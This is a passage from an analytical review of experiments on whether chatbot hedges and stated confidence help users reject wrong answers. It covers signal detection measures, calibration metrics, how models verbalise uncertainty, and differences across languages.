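Other tasks can require a much larger share of hedges to fall on wrong answers before hedging breaks even. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, one group saw hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high. This group accepted 41% of the hedged wrong moves, compared with 57% among people who saw the same moves without hedges. It also accepted only 49% of the hedged correct moves, compared with 87%. Because acceptance fell by about 16 points for wrong moves and about 37 for correct ones, 70% of the hedges would have to fall on wrong moves to break even. In the experiment 69% did (29 of 42), so the hedges prevented about as many accepted errors as they caused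 rejections of correct moves. The 16-point difference was not significant, and the 37-point difference is only a descriptive estimate from 13 moves.

### More discerning, or only more doubtful

In the medical experiment, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more points than acceptance of correct ones. Doubt alone can produce this pattern, even if readers are no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose readers accept any answer whose plausibility seems above a certain threshold. Most correct answers seem well above it, while many wrong ones seem only just above it. If a hedge makes readers raise the threshold, they will reject more wrong answers than correct ones.

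Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It converts each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The distance between the positions for correct and wrong answers, called *d*′, measures how well people tell them apart, regardless of how readily they accept answers overall. A *d*′ of zero would mean that they couldn't tell them apart. The plain group accepted 88.5% of correct answers, which converts to 1.20, and 67.0% of wrong ones, which converts to 0.44, so its *d*′ is 0.76.

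| Answers | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| General group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| General group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

By this measure, people were no better at judging hedged answers than unhedged ones from the same chatbot. The value barely changed in the first-person group, and the fall in the general group is small enough to be due to chance. Hedging an answer seems only to have made people doubt it more.

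But the first-person group was more discerning than the plain group on both hedged and unhedged answers. The difference is about three times its standard error, although the calculation uses group averages and ignores differences between people and questions. Perhaps seeing "I'm not sure" a few times led people to check the chatbot's unhedged answers too. The first-person group reported doing their own internet searches on more questions than the plain group (27.0% against 19.1%) and reading the linked sources on more (85.5% against 74.7%), but neither difference was significant.

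### Disclaimers and highlights when people can't look things up

In the LSAT experiment, Bo and colleagues asked their 400 participants not to use outside help. Each person did two LSAT questions and two estimation tasks, answering before and after seeing the model's advice.

One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer, which reminded them to verify it because "I may not have complete information about your context." The other two groups saw advice with uncertain words highlighted or with the answer left implicit. These are the results for LSAT questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

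| Advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With highlights | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The highlights mostly made people more doubtful. They lowered reliance on wrong advice by 18 points and on correct advice by 14, though the second drop was not significant. With the disclaimer, people followed less wrong advice and, if anything, slightly more correct advice. It was the only change that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). It also gave people a better sense of when they were right, as their confidence rose less after following wrong advice than after following correct advice.

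That makes the disclaimer the best evidence here that a few cautious words can reduce overreliance without causing underreliance, but the evidence is weak. Bo and colleagues ran twelve tests of this ratio across the two kinds of task, and one result at p = 0.04 would not be surprising by chance. The disclaimer was also identical on every answer, so people couldn't use it to work out which advice to doubt. If the effect is real, they must have found the errors themselves, without spending much longer on the advice than the group with no disclaimer.

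In the estimation tasks, participants guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in photographed jars. None of the changes improved the ratio in these tasks, whether the researchers counted any move towards the advice as reliance or only near-complete adoption. By the stricter standard, highlights significantly reduced adoption of good advice, from 47% to 30%, and adoption of bad advice fell from 32% to 23%. The disclaimer significantly reduced adoption of bad advice, from 32% to 21%, but adoption of good advice also fell, though not significantly, from 47% to 39%.

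The contrast between the tasks suggests that people can check advice without searching the web. Someone who doubts advice about an LSAT question can reread the passage and test the argument, while someone who doubts an estimate of 700 jellybeans can only guess again, because many of the beans are hidden. But the advice on the jars was longer and more detailed, which could also explain the contrast.

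### Hedges beside a source that doesn't fit

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park from Seoul National University, directly examined how people check chatbot answers. It was presented at a workshop in November 2025. Six people answered trivia questions with help from a version of ChatGPT, and some of its answers began with "I'm not sure". Each answer came with a source that either supported it or was a working link to something unrelated. Participants could open the source but could not search elsewhere.

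They opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. Hedges also lowered acceptance:

| Source | Accepted without a hedge | Accepted with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Unrelated to the answer | 60.0% | 50.0% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that hedges reduced acceptance when the source was unrelated but had little effect when it fitted. Each percentage comes from 60 answers, so hedges reduced acceptance by six answers when the source was unrelated and by four when it fitted. A difference of two answers is far too small to support their conclusion, and the paper reports no significance tests.

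The study also doesn't show whether hedges lead people to reject errors without also rejecting correct answers. Half of the chatbot's answers were correct, but Sohn and colleagues balanced correctness separately from whether the source fitted, and they don't report acceptance of correct and wrong answers. A correct answer could come with an unrelated source, so people who rejected answers with unrelated sources would have rejected correct answers as well as errors.

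Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. When people opened an answer's source, they accepted 58% of the answers if the source fitted and 16% if it was unrelated. If these are simple shares of answers, then among the answers whose source they didn't open, people must have accepted nearly all of those with an unrelated source and about 62% of those with a fitting one. They should have had little way of telling these two groups apart without opening the sources. The increase in checking is the more interesting result and would be worth testing again with a few hundred people.

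### Whether checking makes a hedge selective

The group without a chatbot in the medical experiment gives a rough idea of how much checking could help. Nearly all its members searched the internet, and the group got 77.9% right on the questions the chatbot answered correctly and 64.7% on those it answered wrongly.

Suppose adding a hedge to plain answers leads some readers to ignore the chatbot and research the question themselves. If they do as well as the group without a chatbot, their accuracy falls by 10.6 points when the chatbot is right and rises by 31.7 points when it is wrong. The hedge therefore raises their accuracy overall only if more than 25% of the answers carrying it are wrong. Readers who can't check, and guess "yes" or "no" instead, lose 38.5 points when the chatbot is right and gain 17 when it is wrong, so the hedge raises their accuracy only if more than 69% of those answers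 are wrong.

The estimate for first-person hedges (26% to 31%) is close to the figure for people who check, and the estimate for general hedges (43%) lies between that figure and the 69% for people who don't. The puzzle experiment, where people couldn't see the board, gave about 70%. Its close match with 69% is partly luck because the tasks are so different, but the estimates are consistent with the idea that hedges are more selective when people can check.

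The puzzle experiment also found that people who could check the AI's moves rejected more of the wrong ones, even without hedges. Among people who read the AI's original vague messages, those who couldn't see the board accepted 79.0% of correct moves and 78.3% of wrong ones, so they couldn't tell them apart. Those who could see it accepted 64.8% of correct moves and 30.1% of wrong ones. But Poelitz and colleagues had no group that saw both the board and the hedges, so their experiment can't show whether being able to check makes hedges more selective, lowering acceptance of wrong moves more than correct ones.

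Giving people a way to check an answer isn't enough if they don't use it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people had a search panel beside the answer, but one of the uncertainty displays led them to search less.

Researchers could test whether checking makes hedges selective by randomly allowing half of the participants to search the internet, blocking the rest, and adding hedges to randomly chosen answers in both groups. Each question should have a correct and a wrong version of the chatbot's answer, as in the LSAT experiment. If the explanation is right, *d*′ should be higher for hedged answers than for unhedged ones among people who can search, but not among people who can't. The researchers should also log searches rather than rely on people's own reports.

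Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those so far. Suppose hedges lower acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points in both groups, and acceptance of correct answers by 4 points among people who can search and 15 among those who can't. If the answers are independent, researchers would need roughly 900 people answering eight questions each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups. They could add a group that sees no hedges but has to check every answer. If that group did as well as the people who saw hedges, the benefit would come from checking, and any prompt that got people to check might work as well as a hedge.

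## Whether chatbots hedge on the answers they get wrong

The medical experiment suggests that hedging more answers raises users' accuracy only if at least about 26% to 31% of those answers are wrong when the hedge is "I'm not sure", or about 43% when it is "It's not clear". Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, and Poelitz and colleagues could place theirs on wrong moves only because they knew which moves were wrong. A chatbot in actual use needs a measure of confidence that is lower for its errors than for its correct answers, and wording that conveys this confidence to readers.

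### Internal confidence and what readers see

Language models assign a probability to every possible next word as they write, and these probabilities could provide that signal. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and treat the highest as the model's internal confidence in its answer.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They used 350 exam questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its internal confidence. They chose questions from across the range of internal confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to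 63% of them.

In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Each person saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct, without seeing the models' internal confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

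ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them, and 45 of those (75%) are correct, a gap of 15 points. It states 60% confidence in the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are correct, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, or 0.11. Both gaps add to the total, even though the chatbot is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

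A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, so Steyvers and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
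| ECE: internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers even more confident but didn't help them spot errors. Their AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 without any explanation. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, compared with 9 for the versions without an explanation.

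#### Matching the wording to the probabilities

The matched wording in the table expresses more doubt when the model's internal confidence is lower. For GPT-3.5, it was "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. Matching the wording to confidence closed between a third and two-thirds of the AUC gap between readers and models, and reduced readers' calibration error for all three models.

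No participant used a chatbot that followed this rule. Everyone saw the three levels of confidence regardless of the model's probabilities, and Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording fit the rule. They also picked the thresholds that gave the best results in each experiment, which makes the figures look better. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, both better than with ordinary explanations. They found the same pattern with 81 more people, who saw versions of the original explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure.

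Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers to the exam questions, but it did not make their own choices more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. A hedge can lead people to doubt answer B, but those who don't know the subject still can't tell whether to pick A, C or D. In the medical experiment, people only had to reject a wrong "yes" to be right, and they could search the internet.

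Asking a model to hedge can also cause errors. Steyvers and colleagues produced the doubtful answers by telling the model to explain why it was not sure. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered a physics question with A, but its short doubtful explanation ended by giving D as the correct answer. It would be safer to keep the original answer and add the hedge separately.

### How well the signal has to separate errors

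An AUC of 0.75 is well above chance, but it may not be enough for a chatbot that is usually right. Suppose a developer hedges the least confident answers and sets the threshold so that half of all errors get a hedge. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for correct and wrong answers, the AUC determines how many correct answers get a hedge too:

| AUC | Correct answers hedged | Share of hedges on errors, if 10% of answers are wrong | Share of hedges on errors, if 30% are wrong |
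|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36% | 13% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 25% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 3.5% | 61% | 86% |

With an AUC of 0.75 and 30% of answers wrong, the hedges are well above the rough break-even rates from the medical experiment. With only 10% wrong, they fall just short of the rate for first-person hedges and far short of the rate for general ones. Reaching these rates therefore gets harder as chatbots become more accurate, unless their confidence also gets better at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones. The rates are lower when accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a correct answer. If it does five times as much harm, an AUC of 0.6 would be roughly enough.

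Internal probabilities can have an AUC above 0.75. On a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time and its internal probabilities had an AUC of 0.85. On the same assumptions, about 55% of its hedged answers would be wrong. GPT-4o, an older model, could probably have hedged usefully on trivia if its wording had matched its internal probabilities.

### The confidence that models state

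Many widely used models don't expose their internal probabilities, so researchers often have to ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how closely these reports track accuracy. Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence on either a verbal scale or a scale from 0 to 100. Later, each model received its own answer and either passed it on to an imaginary user or replaced it with "I don't know".

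The word ratings separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.65, and the numerical ratings with 0.51 to 0.68. Internal probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.80 on the same questions. But the stated ratings predicted whether the model would later keep its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The median AUC was 0.13 higher with words and 0.20 higher with numbers. With internal probabilities, the difference was about 0.02.

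Once Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the internal probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether the model kept its answer, but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. He reports the same pattern in four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A hedge based on stated confidence would therefore partly mark answers the model is likely to withdraw, including correct ones, and miss errors it is likely to keep.

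If a model reports the same confidence for every answer, that number can't show which answers to hedge. On one of the two benchmarks, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 in more than 98% of cases. Older models have had a similar problem with medical questions. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 655 exam questions and two rephrasings of each. Average confidence was 76.1% on correct answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. GPT-4o had one of the larger gaps, with 64.4% on correct answers and 59.0% on wrong ones.

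#### Whether newer models do better

Some recent models show signs of improvement. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, while Llama 4 Scout was systematically overconfident when wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predicted which open problems in geometry it could settle, with an AUC of 0.714 across 87 problems. That is respectable for research mathematics, but predicting success on a problem is different from judging an answer already given.

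*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared models by their Brier scores, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141 depending on how much reasoning it did. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% every time.

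Like good calibration, a good Brier score doesn't show that a model can flag its errors. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 0.10 by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested the leading models of six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents, several times each, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When they had to search the full collection, they were right 67.5% to 80.5% of the time, depending on the model. Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so a developer could not have used the ratings to decide which answers to hedge. An audit of the automatic grader found that several of the paper's conclusions depend on how the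 grader marked the answers.

These questions often required a model to combine facts from several documents, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary factual questions. On a separate and much easier chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time with an average confidence of 97.9, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time with an average confidence of 97.8. A user who had learned to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence scores would therefore trust Gemini 3.1 Pro's too much.

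#### More confidence in the model's own answers

Part of the problem may be that the model is rating its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families a question and a proposed answer, presenting the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by 15.8 points when measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 points when given as a percentage, and 26.8 points when given as a verbal rating.

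A developer could use this by presenting each answer to the model as the user's before asking for a rating. In the experiment, this reduced the ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. But they asked about all four options for each question, and three were always wrong, so almost any drop in confidence would have improved calibration. If confidence falls equally for correct and wrong answers, their ranking stays the same, so the percentages are better calibrated but no more useful for picking out errors.

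### Whether "very likely" means the same to both sides

A model with an informative signal of its uncertainty must still put it into words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined this step in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then asked each question repeatedly and measured how often the new responses contradicted the original. They counted an answer as fully confident if none of the new responses contradicted it.

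Researchers calculated the average confidence behind each phrase, such as "I think", and tested how well it predicted the confidence behind the same phrase on other questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set but 0.26 on questions from other sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0.08 and 0.12. A user who learns how much confidence a phrase from GPT-5 conveys on one subject may therefore misread it on another.

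The different phrases also reflected similar levels of confidence. Most models ranked phrases fairly consistently across subjects, but much of that consistency came from counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, whether an answer has a hedge seems to be more informative than which hedge it has. A developer might do better with one clear hedge than with several meant to show different degrees of confidence.

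Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions of uncertainty, then calculated the values that best predicted when a model's answers were right. People take "very likely" to mean about 85%, but its fitted value for GPT-4o on a set of science questions was 36%. "I think" had a fitted value of 71%, although people rate it at only 63%. A reader would therefore have trusted "very likely" more, even though "I think" was the better sign of a correct answer.

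These values come from one older model and one set of questions, and they are weights in a statistical model, not measured accuracy. The fitted value for "likely" was exactly zero, but that probably doesn't mean every answer containing the word was wrong. The broader tests are more reliable. With the human ratings, the wording of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 separated correct from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where it sounded slightly less sure when it was right (AUC 0.41).

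Giving a model the correct probabilities doesn't solve the wording problem either. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, most of them small but including GPT-5.4, the numerical output of an imaginary forecast and had them choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the numbers, especially when describing certainty. Supplying precalculated key statistics did not fix this. A fixed rule that converts a number into a phrase would avoid the problem, because the developer rather than the model would choose the words.

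### What misplaced confidence does to later reliance

Users may also remember being misled. In the games with Marvin, five confidently worded errors seem to have made people doubt correct answers afterwards. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found a similar loss of trust when confidence was given as a percentage. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a simulated AI's answer to an invented question and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result.

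For the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was between 45% and 85% on correct answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. Another group saw the same kind of answers except in rounds 11 to 15, when every answer was wrong and the AI's confidence was between 70% and 100%. This group bet 5 cents on average and got 78% of its judgements right, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group.

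Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. The results below leave out the misleading rounds, which the 78% may include:

| Confident errors | Later winnings | Correct judgements, to round 40 | Correct judgements, after round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 92% | 92% | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | 188¢ | 87% | 88% | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | 193¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.9¢ |
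| 5 | 158¢ | 86% | 90% | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | 147¢ | 80% | 86% | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | 118¢ | 72% | 84% | 5.8¢ |

After five errors, people eventually judged the answers almost as well as the control group but still bet less on their judgements. They had apparently relearned how to interpret the percentages without regaining the confidence to act on them. A single error did not significantly affect betting.

Five correct answers given with very low confidence also did lasting harm. People who saw them later won 4.2 cents per round, compared with 5.2 in the control group and 4.0 after five confident errors. In the games with Marvin, people recovered fully from underconfidence, but they lost no points there for looking up a correct answer, whereas in the betting game they lost money if they rejected one. Hedging on correct answers may therefore do lasting harm when people are penalized for doubting them.

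The simulated percentages were much more informative than those of real models. Outside the misleading rounds, every answer above 55% was correct and every answer below 45% was wrong, which gives an AUC of about 0.96, so participants had good reason to trust the numbers again. Users of a real chatbot would keep seeing confident errors, so they might never regain their trust, or might learn to ignore the numbers.

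Teaching people about miscalibration can make them distrust an AI's answers as well as its stated confidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants who received help in judging an AI's calibration appropriately trusted an overconfident AI less. But they also put less trust in the predictions and overall ability of an underconfident AI, even though it was more reliable than its stated confidence suggested.

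### Errors with high confidence behind them

Even a perfectly calibrated chatbot that represents its confidence honestly won't hedge every wrong answer. Suppose it gives 900 answers with 95% confidence and 100 with 60%. It will be wrong on 45 of the first group and 40 of the second. If it hedges only the less certain answers, more than half of its errors will appear without a hedge.

Informative hedges could make unhedged errors more persuasive, because people learn to trust answers without hedges. Suppose a chatbot makes 85 errors, and people would accept 80% of them, or 68, if it never hedged. If it hedges on 40 of the errors, people accept half of those but 95% of the other 45, for a total of about 63. The hedges prevent 12 accepted errors, but the extra trust in unhedged answers adds back about 7.

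Chatbots give many wrong answers with high confidence. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, hedging every answer with a stated confidence of 90% or less would have missed about 44% of the errors. Asking the model again doesn't necessarily reveal these errors, because it can give the same wrong answer every time. Liu and Cohan's method would count such an answer as fully confident.

A developer needs information from outside the model to catch these errors. If tests show that a chatbot is often wrong about drug approvals, the developer could hedge all its answers on that subject, but this would also hedge many correct ones. Sánchez proposes linking each claim to the document that supports it, so that readers can check the claim regardless of the model's confidence. This works only if readers open the links, and many participants in the medical experiment never opened one.

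### Measuring where real hedges fall

Most of the recent studies asked models to rate their confidence or told them to hedge, so they don't show which answers a chatbot hedges when a user simply asks a question. A company could find out by randomly sampling real factual questions from its users and the replies they received. Graders would see the answers with the hedges removed, so that the wording couldn't influence them, and check each one against reliable sources. The company would publish three figures for each subject: the share of wrong answers that were hedged, the share of correct answers that were hedged, and the share of hedged answers that were wrong.

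The sample would have to be large, because errors are rare in a good chatbot. To estimate the share of errors that include a hedge, accurate to within 5 percentage points, graders would need about 385 errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, they would have to check about 7,700 answers to find that many. The company would also have to repeat the study after major updates, since a new model may hedge differently.

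These figures would show whether the hedges fall on errors, but not whether they do so often enough to help. To test that, researchers could show the same answers to three groups of people. The first group would see the chatbot's own hedges, the second would see the same number of hedges on randomly chosen answers, and the third would see no hedges. The chatbot's placement is useful if the first group accepts fewer errors than the second without rejecting more correct answers. The first group should also do better than the third after researchers weigh the harm of accepting an error against the harm of rejecting a correct answer. Researchers should separately report how often people accept unhedged errors, because even well-placed hedges could make the chatbot's most confident mistakes harder to notice.

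## Whether the laboratory effects hold in ordinary use

In the medical experiment, participants typically spent about 20 minutes with a chatbot they had never seen. Ordinary users return to the same product for months, often with questions that matter to them, and nobody checks that they are paying attention. Any of these differences could make hedges more or less effective outside the laboratory, but researchers have tested only a few.

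### Frequent errors and frequent hedges

Half of the answers in the medical experiment were wrong, and the break-even error rates suggest that this probably exaggerates the benefit of hedging. Frequent errors could also make people take hedges more seriously, but only if they notice the errors, and people who saw plain answers still rated the chatbot as highly competent. Xu and colleagues varied the accuracy of advice in their word game and found the same pattern at both levels, but their groups were small.

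The chatbot also hedged half of its answers, which may have made each hedge weaker. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team as the games with Marvin, comes closest to testing this. As in the first task with Marvin, the 50 participants saw only the opening words of each reply to a geography question. Each participant saw replies from two agents, and both agents used moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" in 20 of their 30 replies. In the other ten, one agent used strengtheners and the other used hedges.

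People relied on the middling phrases 52.4% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57.4% when they came from the doubtful one. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%.) A phrase seems to sound less sure when the phrases around it sound surer. If so, a hedge from a chatbot that seldom hedges should stand out more, and the medical experiment may understate the effect of a single hedge.

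The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The paper reports a difference 62 times its standard error, but the calculation seems to count 1,000 resamples of the data as new observations. Participants made about 1,000 real choices about these phrases for each agent, so the difference would be a little over two standard errors. The experiment also didn't vary how often an agent said "I'm not sure" while keeping everything else the same.

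Participants were also less willing to work with the doubtful agent again (39.8%) than with the confident one (74%). But the doubtful agent never sounded certain about anything, which would be an unusual design for a product.

### A fictional system and questions with nothing at stake

Kim and colleagues called their chatbot "AI system A". People had no history with it, so its wording may have influenced them more than wording from a chatbot they already trusted. This probably inflates the measured effect, although a hedge could be more alarming from a familiar chatbot that normally sounds certain. No experiment seems to have compared the same hedges under a fictional name and a real one.

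Zhou and colleagues started half of one agent's replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by only 1.7 points on average, which could easily be chance. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance, but this is between people who judged the agent's competence differently, so it doesn't show that the greetings caused the difference.

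The subject of the question had a clearer effect. Another group of 50 people relied on hedged answers 14.6% of the time in mathematics and 12% in algebra, but only 6% to 7% in philosophy, religion and law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation. Hedging may therefore protect people less from errors in mathematics than in law.

The yes-or-no format probably also inflates the gain in accuracy, since wording that better matched the model's confidence didn't improve people's own choices on the multiple-choice questions Steyvers and colleagues used.

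The effect of having no personal stake is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues paid participants $5 to find the answers to medical questions they had no reason to care about. Someone deciding whether to take a drug might check even an unhedged answer, so a hedge would make less difference. Someone who is merely curious might not check even a hedged one. *U-Lens* interviewed 12 daily users of language models, and some said they left a doubtful point alone if it didn't matter much or would be hard to check. The medical experiment probably overstates the effect on casual questions, because participants were asked to find the right answer. It could overstate or understate the effect on serious questions, and no experiment on hedged answers seems to have varied the stakes.

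### Participants who passed the checks

Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 complete responses (38.4%), using criteria they had set in advance. They also required workers to have completed at least 2,000 earlier tasks with an approval rating of 99% or higher. These precautions were reasonable, because pilot studies without strict requirements had produced poor data, but they favour people who read carefully, and careful readers are more likely to notice a hedge. The measured effect is therefore probably larger than it would be among people who skim an answer on a phone.

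The exclusions may also have affected the comparison between groups. If the 656 people were divided evenly, the researchers kept about 70% of those without a chatbot, 63% of those who saw plain answers and 56% to 57% of those who saw hedges. The difference between the plain group and the hedge groups is small enough to be due to chance. The share kept in the group without a chatbot differs more from the rest, perhaps because that group's task was shorter. This difference makes the group's accuracy a less reliable benchmark than random assignment would suggest.

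A simple check would be to repeat the analysis with the excluded participants added back. Many of them may have been bots or people clicking at random, which would dilute any real effect, so the result would be a lower limit on the effect rather than a better estimate of it.

### Hedges in other languages

The experiments on hedging have mostly used English, but languages differ in how often people hedge and what they mean by it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included examples of both certain and uncertain wording, so the results show how the models express confidence when asked to, not how often they do so unprompted.

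The models broadly followed the habits of each language. GPT-4o used hedges in 59% of its Japanese answers, and strengtheners in 42% of its English, 53% of its German and 80% of its Mandarin answers.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three pairings: English with French, German or Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced so few hedges in it. Each person judged the openings of replies to 30 hard geography questions in each language. Because the same people judged both languages in a pairing, a difference between the languages is less likely to come from one group being more trusting than another.

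| Measure | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answers with strengtheners that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| How often people relied on strengtheners | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Overreliance risk (the two multiplied) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The risk of people accepting errors is substantial in all four languages because GPT-4o often sounded certain when it was wrong, and people relied on answers with strengtheners (phrases that express certainty) more than half the time. With the smallest Llama model, the risk ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese. People relied even more on plain answers, so leaving out strengtheners wouldn't solve the problem.

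Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, and more hedging did not make them safer. This is presumably because a phrase like "I think" is routine politeness in Japanese and signals less doubt. A developer who translated "I'm not sure, but" word for word might therefore give Japanese users a weaker warning.

Rathi and colleagues conclude that Japanese speakers face about 1.5 times the risk that English speakers do. But their measure covers only answers with strengtheners, and GPT-4o used fewer of those in Japanese. Since 59% of its Japanese answers had hedges, at most 41% had strengtheners. Across all answers, the chance that someone relies on a wrong answer with a strengthener is about 3.1% in English, 5.1% in German and at most 4.8% in Japanese. The Japanese figure would be lower than the English one if fewer than about 27% of the Japanese answers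 had strengtheners. These figures leave out wrong answers with hedges, which Japanese speakers were more willing to accept, so the overall ranking is still unknown.

### Doubt inside a long answer

In ordinary use, chatbot answers often run to several paragraphs, and readers can't tell which claim to check from an "I'm not sure" at the top or a single percentage.

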